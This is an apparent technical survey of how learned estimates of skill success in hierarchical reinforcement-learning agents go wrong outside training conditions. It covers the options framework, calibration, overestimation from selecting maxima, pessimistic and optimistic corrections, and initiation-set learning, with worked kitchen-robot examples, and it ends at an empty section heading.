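# How reliable learned estimates of skill success are outside their training conditions, in hierarchical agents

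## Skills, selectors and the estimates that link them

A hierarchical agent is an AI system that makes decisions on more than one level. The lower level consists of skills, which are learned behaviours, such as opening a drawer, that run for many small steps until a stopping condition holds. The upper level is a selector that chooses which skill to run next. Many household robots work this way, as do software agents in which one language model hands parts of a job to tools or other models. Choosing well depends on predicting which skills will work in the current situation. In many designs, a model trained on past attempts makes this prediction by computing a number, called a learned estimate, from the current state. The estimate can be accurate in situations like those in the training data and badly wrong elsewhere.

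Suppose a kitchen robot is asked to clean up coffee spilled on a table. Its skills include going to the counter, opening the drawer, picking up the sponge, picking up a cloth and wiping the table. No single skill can clean up the spill, and most are useless at any given moment because the robot cannot wipe with an empty gripper or open a drawer from across the room.

### The options framework

The usual formal definition of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward how to act. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, started from the Markov decision process, the field's standard model. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a; it then receives a reward and arrives in a new state, and both depend only on s and a. An option is a course of action that stretches over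 many such steps. It is a triple, o = (I, π, β):

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. For opening the drawer, these might be the states in which the robot stands at the counter with a free gripper and a closed drawer within reach.
- The policy π gives the probability of each low-level action in each state, here small movements of the arm and gripper.
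- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. It could be 1 once the drawer is open, 1 if the gripper has slipped off the handle, and 0 in between.

Suppose the selector picks this option in state s. The robot draws a movement from π(a | s), makes it and arrives in a new state s′, where the option stops with probability β(s′). If the option doesn't stop, the robot draws another movement from π(a | s′), and so on. The selector chooses again only after the option stops. Formally, the selector is a policy over options, μ(o | s), which assigns probabilities to the options in O(s), the set of options whose initiation sets contain s.

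Under this arrangement, called call-and-return, the robot must finish a badly chosen skill before it can pick another. Sutton and colleagues also analysed a variant in which the agent compares the value of continuing with the value of switching at every step, and drops the option if switching is better. The robot can then abandon a hopeless attempt at the drawer, but it also depends more on the estimates, because it uses them during skills as well as between them.

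*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses the triple unchanged, but researchers have often treated the initiation set more loosely. In 1999 the example was a hand-written docking routine for a mobile robot, which its designer might define only for states where the battery charger is in sight. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, notes that many later methods let every option start anywhere, while others replace the yes-or-no set with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (Wan and Sutton, 2022) uses an "interest function", the probability that the agent may initiate the option in a given state, to reduce the number of options a planner has to consider.

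*Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2023) defines a skill's initiation set as the states from which the skill succeeds with a probability above a threshold T. This is the most useful definition for studying the reliability of selectors. The agent has to learn the set from experience, and an error in the estimated probability is also an error about which skills are available.

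### When a value is a probability of success

Reinforcement learning uses value functions to express expected future reward. V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first. Designers usually discount future rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

Suppose a skill earns a reward of 1 when it ends in success and 0 otherwise, every run eventually ends, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The total reward of a run is then 1 or 0, so its expected value is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success). Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) rely on this identity for a kitchen robot in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*.

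With discounting the identity fails. If p(k) is the probability that the skill succeeds after exactly k steps, and success is worth 1 at the moment it comes, then the value of the skill is the sum of p(k) · γᵏ over all k. Sutton and colleagues describe the corresponding quantity in their own framework as a combination of how likely an outcome is and how long it takes. Say the robot can fetch a cloth from the drawer, which takes 100 steps and always works, or snatch the sponge from the edge of the sink, which takes 10 steps and works half the time. With γ = 0.99:

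- cloth: 1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37
- sponge: 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.45

A selector that picks the higher value chooses the sponge and fails half the time, although the cloth would never have failed. Both values are exact, so learning error does not explain the choice. At this discount, a delay of 69 steps lowers a skill's value as much as halving its chance of success, and a skill that always works has a lower value than the sponge if it takes 79 steps or more.

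Whether the sponge is the worse choice depends on what happens after a failed snatch. If the sponge falls behind the sink and cannot be recovered, the robot gets only one try. If the robot can keep snatching until it succeeds, it needs 20 steps on average, that policy has a value of about 0.83, and the sponge is the sensible choice. The option value Q(s, o), as Sutton and colleagues define it, reflects this difference because it includes the reward from skill o and from everything the selector does afterwards. It therefore does not measure skill o alone, and a poor skill with a good fallback can have a high option value.

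The reward can also break the identity. To speed up learning, a designer may give the robot a small reward for every centimetre the gripper moves towards the handle, and the total can then be almost any number. Bagaria and colleagues mention earlier work that used ordinary value functions of this kind to identify where skills would succeed, but had trouble finding a sensible threshold. They use two separate functions. One has whatever reward and discount suit the skill's training. The other, which they call the initiation value function, has a 0-or-1 success signal, no discount and an output limited to between 0 and 1. Even this function does not distinguish between kinds of failure, so a grasp that closes on air and one that knocks a glass off the counter both count as 0.

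There are two common ways to learn a success probability. The simpler is to run the skill from many states, label each state 1 or 0 according to how the run ended, and train a classifier on the labels. Temporal-difference learning instead moves the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the next state. If a failed run passed through the same states as a successful one, the early part of the failed run then gets some credit, whereas the classifier's training data would label it all 0. With either method, the data constrain the estimate only near states the robot has visited, and the network extrapolates everywhere else.

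### Three selection rules

The plainest rule is to take the available option with the highest estimate:

argmax over o in O(s) of Q(s, o)

Sutton and colleagues show that, for a given set of options, choosing the one with the highest Q-value is optimal when Q is the true optimal value function. This guarantee no longer holds when Q is learned, and taking the maximum of several noisy estimates favours options whose values are overestimated.

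A robot that follows spoken instructions needs more than feasibility, since it could succeed at opening the drawer all day long without cleaning anything. Ahn and colleagues therefore multiply the success estimate by a relevance score w, the probability that a language model assigns to the skill as the next step of the instruction:

argmax over o of P(success | s, o) · w(o | instruction)

The product rests on the stated assumption that a successful skill advances the instruction with probability w and a failed skill does not advance it at all.

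Planning ahead calls for a longer product. Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues (2022), in *STAP*, a method for chaining robot skills that were trained separately, score a sequence of H skills by

Q₁(s₁, a₁) · Q₂(s₂, a₂) · … · Q_H(s_H, a_H)

where each a is a set of parameters for one skill, such as the position and angle of a grasp. Each skill earns 1 or 0 in a single decision, so its Q-value is its probability of success. Under the Markov assumption the successes are independent once the states and parameters are given, which is why the probabilities multiply. The robot has observed only s₁; a learned model predicts the later states. The planner searches for the parameters with the largest product, and if a separate task planner has proposed several sequences of skills, it keeps the most promising one. A sum would not do. Agia and colleagues compare a ten-skill plan with nine estimates of 1 and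 one of 0 to a plan with ten estimates of 0.9. Both sum to 9, but the first plan is certain to fail, while the second succeeds about 35% of the time.

### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate can be good in two senses. It is calibrated if predicted and observed success rates agree, so about 70% of the attempts it puts at 70% succeed. It discriminates if it is higher for attempts that succeed than for attempts that fail, even if it is too high or too low overall. Suppose engineers test the sponge skill 50 times on a clear counter, where it succeeds 45 times, and 50 times on a cluttered one, where it succeeds 25 times.

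| | Clear counter | Cluttered counter | Calibrated | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 0.90 | 0.50 | | |
| Estimator A | 0.70 | 0.70 | yes | no |
| Estimator B | 0.40 | 0.20 | no | yes |
| Estimator C | 0.90 | 0.50 | yes | yes |

The highest-estimate rule uses only the order of the estimates, so it needs discrimination, and the order has to be right across skills as well as across states. If the cloth skill works 60% of the time on either counter and the selector has that figure right, a robot using estimator A will go for the sponge on a cluttered counter, which is the wrong choice even though A is perfectly calibrated. Estimator B would be harmless if the estimates for all the other skills were too low in the same way, but this is unlikely when skills are trained separately. The values that Ahn and colleagues obtained for picking things up ran from about 0.2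 when the skill was impossible to about 0.5 when it succeeded, and they rescaled this range to run from 0 to 1 before use. Without such a correction, the selector can pass over a safe grasp for a mediocre skill with higher estimates.

When a selector multiplies estimated success by relevance, the sizes of the estimates matter as well as their order. Suppose the sponge has a relevance of 0.6 and a true success rate of 0.4, and the cloth has a relevance of 0.3 and a true success rate of 0.9. The correct products are 0.24 and 0.27, which favour the cloth. If the learned success estimates are instead 0.5 and 0.7, they still rank the cloth as more feasible, but the products become 0.30 and 0.21 and the robot chooses the sponge. Multiplying all the estimates by a common factor would not change the choice, because the factor cancels in the comparison. The selector therefore needs correct ratios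 between the estimates, and calibration is the practical way to get them.

Planning requires even more accurate estimates, because errors compound. If every skill in a five-step plan has a true success rate of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.9, the plan has an estimated 59% chance of working but a true chance of 33%. Even if every estimate is too high by the same factor, that factor doesn't cancel when the plans being compared differ in length, because it is multiplied in ten times for a ten-step plan and three times for a three-step plan. Estimates compared with a fixed threshold, such as the T that bounds an initiation set, also need to be calibrated, at least near the threshold.

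Calibration is always relative to some mix of cases. Estimator A is calibrated for a kitchen in which half the counters are cluttered. If the robot moves to a home where nine in ten are cluttered, the skill succeeds 54% of the time, but A's estimate stays at 0.70. The kinds of counter are the same in both places, and only their frequencies differ. Estimator C stays calibrated after the move because its estimates are correct for each kind of counter separately.

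### Four ways of leaving the training conditions

The most familiar departure from training conditions is a state or an object that the training data did not contain. Agia and colleagues tested this by adding distractor blocks to a packing task. They stacked the blocks, tipped them over or put them behind the robot's base, none of which had occurred in the skills' training. A skill may well fail on such a block, but the selector's Q-function still returns a value in its usual range, which is a bigger problem for the selector than the failure itself.

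The world can also change while the states look the same. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill used on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. The probabilities of the next state given s and a have changed, but s has not. If the robot's observations do not distinguish a stuck drawer from a free one, the estimated chance of opening the stuck one stays just as high, and an alarm for unfamiliar inputs will not go off.

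Estimates can also become wrong because the skill itself changes, even if the kitchen does not. Training a classifier on recorded outcomes is sound as long as the skill's policy stays fixed, but in many agents the skill keeps learning after the robot has recorded the outcomes. Bagaria and colleagues describe how an early attempt at the drawer fails and every state along the way gets the label 0. Those labels remain in the data after the skill has become competent, so the estimate is too low. If retraining has made the skill worse in some states, old successes make the estimate too high.

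The last departure arises inside the agent, when one skill ends in a state from which the next skill never started in training. The 1999 framework handles this by omitting the second option if the first ends outside its initiation set, but that requires the set to be known. Agia and colleagues do not know their skills' starting states in closed form, so they cannot check the overlap directly. They warn that a planner which ignores the problem may score its plans with spuriously high Q-values. In their opening example, a robot has to pull a block closer with a hook, and whether it can reach the block depends on how it picks up the hook. The kitchen robot can have the same problem without any unusual object or change in the room. If it has only practised wiping with the sponge gripped in the middle, and its pick-up skill now grips the sponge by a corner, it starts to wipe from a state that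 appears in none of its training runs.

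## Theory: why picking the highest estimate favours overestimates

Suppose a robot has ten skills, each of which would succeed half the time in its current situation. Its estimates of their success rates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If engineers retrained the model many times on fresh data, the estimates for any one skill would average 0.5. After a single training run, though, some estimates are too high and others too low, and the selector picks the skill with the highest one. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen skill has an average estimated success rate of about 65%, even though its true rate is 50%.

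The argument doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on the skills being equally good. Let qᵢ be the true success rate of skill i, q̂ᵢ its estimate, and b the skill that is truly best. The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for b, so its average over the errors satisfies

E[max over i of q̂ᵢ] ≥ E[q̂_b] = q_b

The winner's estimate is therefore at least q_b on average, while its true success rate is at most q_b. The two are equal only if b has the highest estimate every time. The gap grows slowly with the number of skills. In the example, the winner's average estimate is 0.56 with two skills, 0.65 with ten and 0.75 with a hundred.

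Estimates that are right on average in this sense can still be miscalibrated. In the example, skills with estimates near 0.65 succeed half the time, and so do skills with estimates near 0.35. The error does not lower the robot's success rate here, because all ten skills are equally good. It matters when the selector compares the estimate with a threshold or multiplies it with others to estimate a plan's chance of success, or when some estimates have larger errors than others.

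Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where a manager ranks projects by estimated value and picks the top one. They showed that this selection leads to expected disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, with three alternatives of equal true value and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, because the errors then change the winner less often. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation mistake that had made the bias appear to shrink faster than it does. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the best alternative wins 73% of the time. For the robot, this corresponds to three skills with true success rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and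 a winner whose estimate is about 0.05 too high.

### Training on maxima

Q-learning, a standard way to learn a Q-function from experience, takes a maximum at every update. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

If the estimates for s′ are noisy, their maximum is too high on average, and so is the new Q(s, a). That inflated value then enters the maximum used to update the estimates for states that lead to s.

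Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced many failures of neural networks in reinforcement learning to this process. They assumed n actions of equal true value, with estimation errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or about 0.16 for ten actions and ε = 0.2. The update multiplies this error by the discount factor γ.

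They also asked how accurate a network must be for the agent to find the best path to a goal worth 1. Discounting makes the true values rise towards the goal, but on a long path each rise is small. An overestimate larger than the rise can reverse the order of two neighbouring states. With five actions and deliberately unfavourable assumptions, they expected learning to fail unless ε was below about 0.065 for a 10-step path and 0.0094 for a 60-step path. In their simulated navigation task, the robot learned nothing useful at a discount factor of 0.98. One type of network often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1.

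This result gives some support to hierarchies. If the same bound applies to a selector that reaches the goal by choosing ten skills, the selector can tolerate errors about seven times as large as those tolerated by an agent that must choose 60 separate movements. However, the estimates for whole skills may be less accurate.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed that the overestimates can be large even without a neural network. Its agent played roulette with 170 possible one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and could also stop playing at no cost. After 100,000 rounds of updates, with one common setting of the learning rate, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The values were so close together that a few outliers could not explain the error.

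Van Hasselt's remedy divides the experience at random between two Q-functions. One picks the action and the other supplies its value. Their errors are independent, so the second function doesn't tend to overestimate the action that the first one picked. With ten equally good skills, the second function's estimate for the chosen skill averages 0.5, which is correct. When the skills differ, that estimate is on average too low for the best skill, because the first function sometimes picks a worse one. Van Hasselt proved that the method converges to the true optimal values if the agent stores them in a lookup table and keeps trying every action in every state.

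*Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning, despite the earlier remedy. Statisticians are also still working on corrections. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper on estimating the value of a selected treatment, finds that cross-fitting, which also selects on one part of the data and evaluates on another, works best when the treatments are similar. When they differ moderately, methods that repeatedly resample the data often have low error.

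Splitting the data corrects the estimate for the chosen skill, but it doesn't improve any single choice, because the selector still picks the skill with the highest noisy estimate. The independence of the two estimates is also doubtful outside the training conditions. Two networks trained only on sponges gripped in the middle could both greatly overestimate the chance of success with a sponge gripped by a corner.

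### When the unfamiliar skills have the largest errors

So far every estimate has had the same amount of error. Out of distribution, the errors are likely to be larger for some skills than for others, which makes the selector choose badly as well as overestimate the chosen skill's chance of success.

Take a robot with one familiar skill that it knows to succeed 70% of the time. Ten other skills are unfamiliar in the present situation and would succeed only 20% of the time. Their estimates are again right on average, with independent normal errors, but the standard deviation is now 0.3. An unfamiliar skill needs an estimate above 0.7 to win, which means an error of more than 0.5, or 1.67 standard deviations. The probability of this is about 4.8% for one skill. For at least one of the ten it is

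1 − 0.952¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

The selector therefore picks an unfamiliar skill in about 39% of cases, and the robot's overall success rate falls from 70% to about 51%. In those cases, the chosen skill's estimate averages more than 0.8, so the unfamiliar skill looks better than the familiar one.

The selector makes this mistake 14% of the time with three unfamiliar skills and 77% of the time with thirty. Adding skills can therefore make the robot perform worse if most of the new ones work poorly in the current situation and the selector's estimates don't reflect this. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026), a thesis on systems that choose among thousands or millions of actions, describes a related problem with recorded data. As the number of actions grows, many appear rarely or never in some contexts, and models that predict their rewards have a strong extrapolation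 bias.

This result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all ten estimates had exactly the same error, they would pass 0.7 together or not at all, and the mistake would occur 4.8% of the time. Errors from a single network probably fall between independent and identical, since the skills share most of the network's parameters. But when a shared error is positive, the network overestimates all the unfamiliar skills at once.

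### Errors along a plan

Overestimates compound when a planner multiplies them, as in the five-step plan earlier. For eight skills, each with an estimate of 0.95 and a true success rate of 0.85, the plan's predicted and actual success rates are

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 and 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27

Selection alone can produce this gap. If the planner picks the skill with the highest estimate from ten equally good skills at every step, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 0.065, the chosen skill's estimate will be about 0.10 too high on average.

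Choosing among whole plans increases the overestimation. Suppose there are 100 plans of eight skills, every skill has a true success rate of 0.85, and every estimate has an independent unbiased error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A plan's predicted success rate, the product of its skill estimates, is still right on average, at 0.27. But relative errors accumulate along the plan, so the predictions have a standard deviation of about 17% of their mean. The plan with the highest prediction has a predicted success rate of about 0.41. Searching over more plans would make that prediction less accurate without finding a better plan, because all the plans are equally good. Real plans usually share skills, which reduces the effect.

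Errors are also likely to be larger where one skill hands over to the next in an unfamiliar state, and the planner may pick a plan because of those errors.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

A common remedy is to lower each estimate by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, and then choose the skill with the highest result:

argmax over i of (q̂ᵢ − uᵢ)

Subtracting one standard deviation (0.3) from each unfamiliar skill's estimate in the earlier example gives a pessimistic estimate. An unfamiliar skill then needs a raw estimate above 1.0 to beat the familiar one, and the selector picks a poor unfamiliar skill about 4% of the time, down from 39%.

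The cost appears when an unfamiliar skill is good. Suppose the robot has the familiar skill and a single unfamiliar one with a true success rate of 0.9. Its estimate also has to exceed 1.0, and it fails to do so about 63% of the time. Without the subtraction, the selector would refuse this skill 25% of the time. The size of the subtraction sets the balance between the two mistakes:

| Subtracted from unfamiliar skills | Picks one of ten poor skills (true rate 0.2) | Refuses one good skill (true rate 0.9) |
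|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 25% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.30 | 4% | 63% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 91% |

The normal distribution allows estimates above 1, but many networks limit their output to between 0 and 1. With that limit, subtracting 0.3 from an unfamiliar skill's estimate leaves at most 0.7, so the skill could never be chosen over the familiar one, however good it was. The penalty lowers the estimate more for long plans because it compounds across skills. If eight skills each have a correct estimate of 0.85 and a penalty of 0.1, the product of the reduced estimates is 0.10, although the plan works 27% of the time.

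Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction instead, which moves each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. Suppose the success rates of new skills average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the errors have the same standard deviation, and both are normally distributed. The corrected estimate is then halfway between 0.5 and the raw one. A raw estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.65 and loses to the familiar skill, while one of 0.95 becomes 0.725 and wins. In the two cases above, selecting by corrected estimates picks a poor skill about 9% of the time and rejects the good one half the time. If the prior expectation is correct, the winner's corrected estimate is no longer too high on average, but an expectation formed in one kitchen can be wrong in the next.

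Both remedies require knowing how large the errors are. If the true standard deviation is 0.3 but the selector subtracts an assumed value of 0.05, the rate of picking a poor skill only falls from 39% to 29%. Out of distribution, an uncertainty estimate can fail for the same reason as the success estimate it is meant to correct, because the model learned both from the same data.

For a lookup table, a designer can count how often each state and action occurred and subtract more from the estimate where the count is low. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same state twice, so it needs to learn which states are similar. Formal statistics doesn't remove this difficulty. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) points out that in a standard Bayesian model with separate parameters for each action, the distribution for an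 action missing from the data, including its uncertainty, is exactly the one the designer assumed beforehand. The paper's method shares information between related actions, which helps if the assumed relations hold.

A count-based penalty also fails when a stuck drawer looks like any other, because the counts for drawers that look like it are high and the penalty is therefore small. Designs that remove states with little data from a skill's initiation set, or discard plans with uncertain skills, have the same problem when they measure unfamiliarity from the observed state alone.

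### What the guarantees require

The case for pessimism has a short proof when the selector makes one choice. Assume that every estimate is within uᵢ of the truth. Let p be the skill with the highest pessimistic estimate and b the truly best skill. Then

q_p ≥ q̂_p − u_p ≥ q̂_b − u_b ≥ q_b − 2u_b

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because the selector chose p. The loss is at most 2u_b. This limit depends only on the uncertainty of the robot's estimate for the best skill, so pessimism can work even when the data cover other skills poorly. For a selector that takes the highest raw estimate, the limit is u_b plus the uncertainty of the skill it picks, which may be one the data barely cover.

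The assumption has to hold for every skill at once, including unfamiliar ones. Aouali and colleagues state it for every combination of context and action. They also note that the pessimistic and ordinary choices are identical if u is the same everywhere. They prefer the ordinary choice in their own work because they judge a method by its average performance over many problems, and pessimism mainly protects against bad cases.

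*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to sequences of decisions. It covers offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. The algorithm estimates values from the recorded rewards and transitions, subtracting a penalty for each state and action at every update. The penalty is large where the recordings contain few examples. It keeps the estimated values at or below the true values of the policy the agent ends up with.

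How close that policy comes to the best one depends on a coverage constant, C*. For every state and action, it compares how often the best policy would go there with how often the recordings do, and C* is the largest of these ratios. If total reward never exceeds 1, as with a single success signal, the expected loss is at most of the order of

√(C* · S · H · ι / N) + C* · S · H · ι / N

Here S is the number of states, N is the number of recorded transitions, H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the task, and ι is a logarithmic factor. With S = 1,000, H = 10 and C* = 10, ten million transitions give a bound of 0.11, ignoring ι and the constants. If coverage is ten times thinner, the same bound requires ten times as much data.

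If the best policy wipes with a corner-gripped sponge in 2% of its decisions and only 0.01% of the recorded decisions do so, C* is at least 200. If the recordings never contain this action, no finite C* exists and the guarantee no longer applies. The data have to cover everything the best policy does, but not everything the robot might do, which is a weaker condition than earlier results required. Kumar and colleagues mention that even a change in starting positions between data collection and use raises C* above 1, and they give robotics as an example.

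The proof also assumes that states can be listed in a table and that the world behaves as it did in the recordings, so it doesn't cover camera images that need a neural network or a drawer that has become stuck. The same paper shows that coverage matters even when an expert provides perfect demonstrations. On some tasks, any learner has a loss of about S · H / N, because the robot can still reach states missing from the data. Unless there is some reason to expect the learner to generalise to those states, offline reinforcement learning can do no better there than simple imitation.

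### Why pessimism slows exploration

An agent that is still learning has a reason to try skills it is unsure about. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1, and starts with an estimate of 0 for both. Its first choice is random. If it picks the action worth 0.1, that action's estimate rises above 0 while the other stays at 0. If the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will never try the better one and will get 0.9 less than it could at every later step.

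Subtracting uncertainty from the estimate makes this trap worse. A robot that avoids an unfamiliar skill collects no data about it, so the uncertainty never falls and the robot keeps avoiding it. A robot that is still learning corrects an overestimate when it tries the skill, fails and lowers the estimate. Overestimates are more dangerous once the estimates are fixed, or if a single failure has serious consequences.

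Rashid and colleagues do the opposite of pessimism and add a bonus to each estimate:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and C and M set the size of the bonus and how fast it fades. They proved that a version of this method explores efficiently with lookup tables. They also showed that without the bonus during action selection, the total loss can grow in proportion to time even in simple tasks.

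The bonus has to come from outside the network, because a network that starts with high values doesn't reliably keep them. In a small regression task, ten networks that started with high outputs were trained on the same few data points. Away from those points, their outputs differed widely, and there was no way to predict beforehand which would stay high. A selector that relies on the raw output in an unfamiliar state may therefore be optimistic or pessimistic by accident. Designers can use a bonus while practice carries little risk and a penalty after deployment, but they still have to choose between the two for a robot that keeps encountering new kitchens.

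### Losing by committing to a skill

A selector can also lose when all its estimates are exact. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, construct a task in which the loss comes from having to finish each skill. The agent moves along a chain of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each with an exit beside it. At every state, the best action takes the agent to the nearby exit with probability ½ and otherwise to the next state in the chain. Reaching the first exit is worth H, the second H − 1, and so on, where H is roughly the length of the task. An agent that can change its mind takes whichever exit it reaches first, and its expected reward is

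½H + ¼(H − 1) + ⅛(H − 2) + … ≈ H − 1

The hierarchical agent has to name an exit in advance and can't choose again until it gets there, so it sensibly names the first one. Half the time it misses and has to travel to the end of the chain and back to the start to try again, passing all the other exits on the way. Its expected reward is only H/2, which for H = 100 is 50, compared with about 99. A kitchen robot would behave similarly if it went to fetch one particular cloth, missed it, and walked past several others to try again.

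The low-level skills in this example are the best possible for the goals they are given, and better estimates would not help. The trouble is that the time they take varies a lot, and the agent cannot act on what it learns during an attempt. Interrupting a skill, as Sutton and colleagues allow, would solve this.

A hierarchical agent can also fall short of the best policy when its skills are reliable, as Chua and colleagues' other example shows. The agent can reach either of two exits with certainty in H/2 steps, or take a short cut that leads to one of them at random within two steps. Both exits are equally good, so the best policy takes the short cut and earns almost H. The hierarchical agent must commit to a particular exit, which it can only be sure of reaching by the slow route, so it earns H/2.

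They also give conditions under which the loss stays small. If the skills are optimal and the best policy needs at most K of them, each able to reach its goal within W steps, the remaining loss is at most of the order of

(γ′K + β(1 + γ′)√K) · W

β measures how much completion times vary relative to their average, and γ′ how much slower the best policy for reaching a particular goal is than the fastest possible run. (The paper writes γ for the latter, which is not the discount factor here.) If movements within each part of the task have no randomness, both are zero and commitment costs nothing.

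With interruption, the robot picks the highest estimate again at every step, so a brief overestimate of another skill can make it abandon one that was about to succeed. Commitment limits how often this can happen. Which approach loses more depends on how variable the skills are and how noisy the estimates are.

### The missing number

Almost every calculation above takes the size of the errors as given, and the results are very sensitive to it. Return to the familiar skill that succeeds 70% of the time and the ten unfamiliar ones that succeed 20% of the time. With no subtraction, the chance that the selector picks an unfamiliar skill depends on the standard deviation of the errors as follows:

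| Standard deviation of the errors | Chance of picking an unfamiliar skill |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 3 in a million |
| 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 82% |

The theory can't be used to determine which row of the table describes a trained network in a new kitchen. It also assumes, for convenience, that errors average out to zero. A network could overestimate success for nearly every unfamiliar object, in which case the selector does worse than the table suggests, or underestimate it, in which case the selector ignores skills that would have worked. To find out, researchers have to run the skills in unfamiliar situations and compare the outcomes with the estimates.

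## Simulation experiments on predicting where a skill will work

This comparison is easier in a simulator. Researchers can put the agent in any state, run the skill, record whether it succeeds, and restore the same state to test a later version of the skill. With a physical robot, someone has to put the drawer, the sponge and the arm back by hand. Researchers can also use a simulator to test states that the agent avoids. If the agent's estimate for a state is wrongly low, it never starts the skill there, so its own records contain no evidence of the mistake.

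Bagaria and colleagues used this to study agents that learn a skill and its initiation set at the same time. In every episode, their program goes through a fixed list of starting states. For each state and skill, it records whether the agent predicts success, runs the skill regardless, and records the outcome. The agent learns only from the runs where it predicted success, so the measurements give it no more experience than its own choices would have.

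### Why a success classifier falls behind its skill

Bagaria and colleagues identify three faults in a success classifier for a skill that is still being learned. Two came up earlier, namely that labels from early failures go out of date and that a failed run gets no credit for its promising parts. Deleting old labels would waste experience, and it is unclear how old a label has to be before it is useless.

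The remaining fault is that the agent never retries states it has excluded. *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues, 2021) had already explained why this makes initiation sets shrink. A success adds a positive example inside the set, so the boundary hardly moves, while a failure adds a negative example there and pulls the boundary inwards. The agent doesn't start the skill from outside the set, so it collects no examples that would push the boundary outwards.

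Bagaria and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can walk to a goal in two steps or use a skill that jumps there directly but works only sometimes. With practice the skill would become the better choice, but an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated value walks every time. Unlike in the earlier example of an agent that never tries the better of two actions, every estimate here can be correct when the agent chooses, but the agent still does worse than it could because it ignores how practice would improve the skill.

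### The Initiation Value Function

They replace the classifier with the Initiation Value Function, written V(s), and train it by temporal-difference learning on single recorded movements. If a movement reached the skill's goal, training moves the estimate for that movement towards 1. Otherwise, training moves it towards the estimate for the next state and the movement the skill's current policy would make there.

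Old recordings remain usable because each one shows only what a single movement did, which doesn't depend on how good the skill was at the time. Unlike Q-learning, the update doesn't take a maximum over noisy estimates, but it can still require extrapolation because the current policy may choose a movement that isn't in the recordings. The method also needs a skill with a clear goal, which excludes skills such as running as fast as possible, where there is no moment of success to predict.

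The agent can use V directly, with a threshold of 0.5 in these experiments, or use it to weight the classifier's training data. If Y is the old label of state s, its weight is

w(s) = Y · V(s) + (1 − Y) · (1 − V(s))

Suppose the data contain three early failures and one recent success from the same state, and V is now 0.8. An unweighted classifier would output 0.25. The weighted classifier counts each failure as 0.2 and the success as 0.8, so it outputs 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57, which puts the state inside the set.

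The weighting has a cost in calibration. If a skill has settled at a success rate of 80%, both the labels and V reflect this, and the weighted classifier's output is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

For a steady rate of 30% the output is about 0.16. States stay on the correct side of 0.5, so this does no harm when the agent only needs to know which skills are available, but a planner that multiplied these outputs would be overconfident about its reliable skills. For the maze task described below, Bagaria and colleagues fixed the weight of every success at 1, on the grounds that skills usually improve. By the same arithmetic, a state with a steady success rate of only 40% then gets an output of 0.53 and enters the set. (They also gave extra weight to whichever label was rarer, which shifts these figures further.)

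Neither method makes the agent retry excluded states, so they add an exploration bonus B(s) and define the initiation set as

I = {s : V(s) + B(s) > T}

This estimate is optimistic. When the program can count attempts, the bonus is c/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has started the skill from s. With c = 0.5, T = 0.5 and V stuck at 0.3, the agent makes seven attempts before the state drops out. When counting is impractical, the bonus is the size of the recent change in V. This favours states where the skill is changing, but a state whose estimate has stayed at the same low value gets no bonus.

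### Accuracy that falls as the skill improves

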